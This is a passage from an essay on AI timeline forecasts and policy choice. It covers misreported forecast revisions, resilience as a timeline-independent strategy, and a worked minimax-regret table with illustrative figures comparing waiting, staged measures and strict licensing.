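| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; AI is speeding up progress as much as the story had it doing five months later | Lifland and colleagues |

The rows describe different milestones, so their dates don't form a single series. News reports often ignored this. The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, a summary of one such story, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that The Guardian and other outlets had made "substantial errors".

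Kokotajlo's 2034 forecast for AGI was still being reported after he had revised it. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. But 2027 had been his most likely year, not his median, and by October he had shortened his timelines twice. Four weeks after the article appeared, he and his colleagues brought their forecast forward to 2027. The article also cited a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. That is a reason to expect that new methods will be needed, but it doesn't show how long they will take.

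The forecast moved later and then earlier again, so people who wanted to delay AI policy and people who wanted to hurry it could each have quoted only the revision that suited them. Sceptics could fairly point out that 2025 had gone more slowly than the story, since its authors had said so. But a policy that depended on the latest revision would have changed direction at least twice in a year.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a proposal. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, all AI research becomes public, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction", but the effects it describes, once the plan is adopted, are meant as predictions. The group says that most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny", which is to write a detailed, plausible story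 in which the proposal succeeds. It applies this test to its own plan first.

Writing such a story forces people to explain who would agree to a policy, how anyone would verify it and what would happen if someone cheated. But a story in which the plan succeeds tests it against only one future, like one of RAND's 200 runs, and the authors chose the assumptions. The obvious next test is a future in which the 2029 agreement comes too late, as it might on the forecast several of the authors made in November 2026. They did say they wanted something like the plan soon because they didn't know how much time remained.

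### Resilience, and whether it is enough

Some policies need much less knowledge of the future. Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is probably the best example of a strategy that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether the attacker is an AI in 2028, an AI in 2050 or a human hacker next week.

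Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning some models or restricting access to others can't be the only protection. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself.

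Kapoor and colleagues doubt many forecasts of explosive progress, partly because expert reviewers in their own first tests firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Yet they want dramatic institutional change, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions just to preserve them. Their position weakens the link between long timelines and inaction, because a government could accept all their doubts about the forecasts and still have a lot to do.

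Resilience also appeals to people who oppose strict regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents it as an alternative to measures such as restricting which models companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. At RAND, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be at the core of national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

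The decision to start building resilience may not depend on when dangerous AI arrives, but the benefit does. Replacing old software across a health service takes years, so if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, most of that work will be unfinished. Resilience also assumes that something will be left to recover, which makes it a good answer to cyberattacks but a poor one to an AI that can take control of the institutions responsible for recovery. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that such an AI would meet the same bottlenecks as any other technology. That claim is their main disagreement with people who want to halt development, and no forecast of the arrival date would settle it.

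Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a broader form of this worry in 2025. He had been advocating policies that were useful on any timeline, such as independent testing of AI, better monitoring of its economic effects and stronger security at AI companies. These would help if powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought these policies would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

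He also saw risks in a stronger response. Publicising a specific danger might persuade policymakers to act quickly, but if the danger didn't materialise, they might ignore the next warning. The publicity might also give somebody the idea of causing the harm. Policies that nobody will regret tend to meet little opposition because they ask little of anyone, which makes them easy to pass but may also make them too weak.

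### A regret table

Suppose a government can wait, adopt staged measures (reporting rules now, with stricter powers ready for later) or introduce strict licensing immediately. The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off by adding the harm from AI to the burden of the policy. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning how much higher an option's total is than the best option's total for that arrival date.

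| Policy | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives after 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (60) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Staged measures | 60 (20) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Strict licensing | 40 (0) | 20 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |

Under minimax regret, a government would choose staged measures, because their largest regret is the smallest among the three options. It can make this choice without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, so people who expect very different timelines could accept it.

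Choosing a policy by a rule that ignores probabilities might be a mistake. Suppose the government has good reason to give arrival in 2028 a probability of 2%, arrival in 2035 a probability of 8% and arrival after 2045 a probability of 90%. The expected cost of waiting is then 5.2 (0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 40), compared with 6.9 for staged measures and 29.4 for strict licensing. Waiting is the best choice in this case, but the government would not choose it under such a rule.

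An analyst using RAND's method would ask what someone would have to believe for waiting to be right. Compared with waiting, staged measures reduce the loss by 40 if AI arrives in 2028 and by 25 if it arrives in 2035, but increase it by 5 if AI arrives after 2045. If 2035 remains four times as likely as 2028, waiting has the lower expected loss only if the combined chance of those two dates is below about 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even if all of that 20% were assigned to 2035, the expected loss would be 7 with staged measures and 8 with waiting.

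Real costs would give a different threshold, but the question would still be useful. People would only have to settle whether the chance of an early arrival is above or below a particular figure, rather than agree on the correct date. They could also see how much a mistake would cost. In the example where waiting is best, a government that chose staged measures anyway would have costs 1.7 higher on average, but 40 lower if AI arrived in 2028. Someone who didn't entirely trust their own probabilities might accept the higher average cost to protect against an early arrival.

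The 2028 column illustrates Clark's worry, since staged measures still lead to a loss of 60 there. Someone confident of an early arrival should prefer strict licensing. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two later dates, licensing becomes the best choice once the chance of arrival in 2028 passes about 43%. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. That range includes 43%, so even people who accept their forecast could disagree about which policy to adopt.

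Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes an emergency halt with a loss of 5 if AI arrives in 2028, 30 if it arrives in 2035 and 90 if it arrives after 2045. The halt's largest regret is 90, so the rule would never select it. But its low loss in 2028 raises the largest regret for staged measures from 20 to 55, and for strict licensing only from 30 to 35. A government using the rule would now choose strict licensing over staged measures, although the losses from both are unchanged. Such a government should be careful about who writes the list of options.

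### When to use a range, a condition or a scenario

A legislature may have to decide whether to create an agency to license powerful AI models before their release. It can convert a range of forecast dates into the probability that advanced AI will arrive before the agency opens. The regret table depends on probabilities of this kind, which conditional statements and scenarios don't provide. But officials often overlook how wide the range is, and the range doesn't indicate whether the agency would do any good.

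A conditional law would bring licensing into force when a model shows a named capability. Such a law could win votes both from legislators who expect that capability in 2027 and from those who expect it in 2060, provided that someone can tell when a model has it.

A scenario might reveal a gap in the law. Suppose a company never releases the most dangerous model and uses it only for research inside its own data centre. An agency that licenses releases would have no authority over it. No probability distribution would have revealed that gap, and a legislature that discovered it in time could extend the law to internal use. The risk is that legislators remember the scenario as a forecast and treat the law as unnecessary when the year in the scenario passes without incident.

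The most useful format therefore depends on what is delaying the decision. If the legislature has a well-designed law and disagrees only about whether to pass it this year, it needs the probability that advanced AI arrives before a later version could take effect. If members will never agree on that probability, a trigger may get the law passed. If nobody has checked how the law could fail, the legislature should start with scenarios, because a better forecast won't help if the law would fail in all of them.
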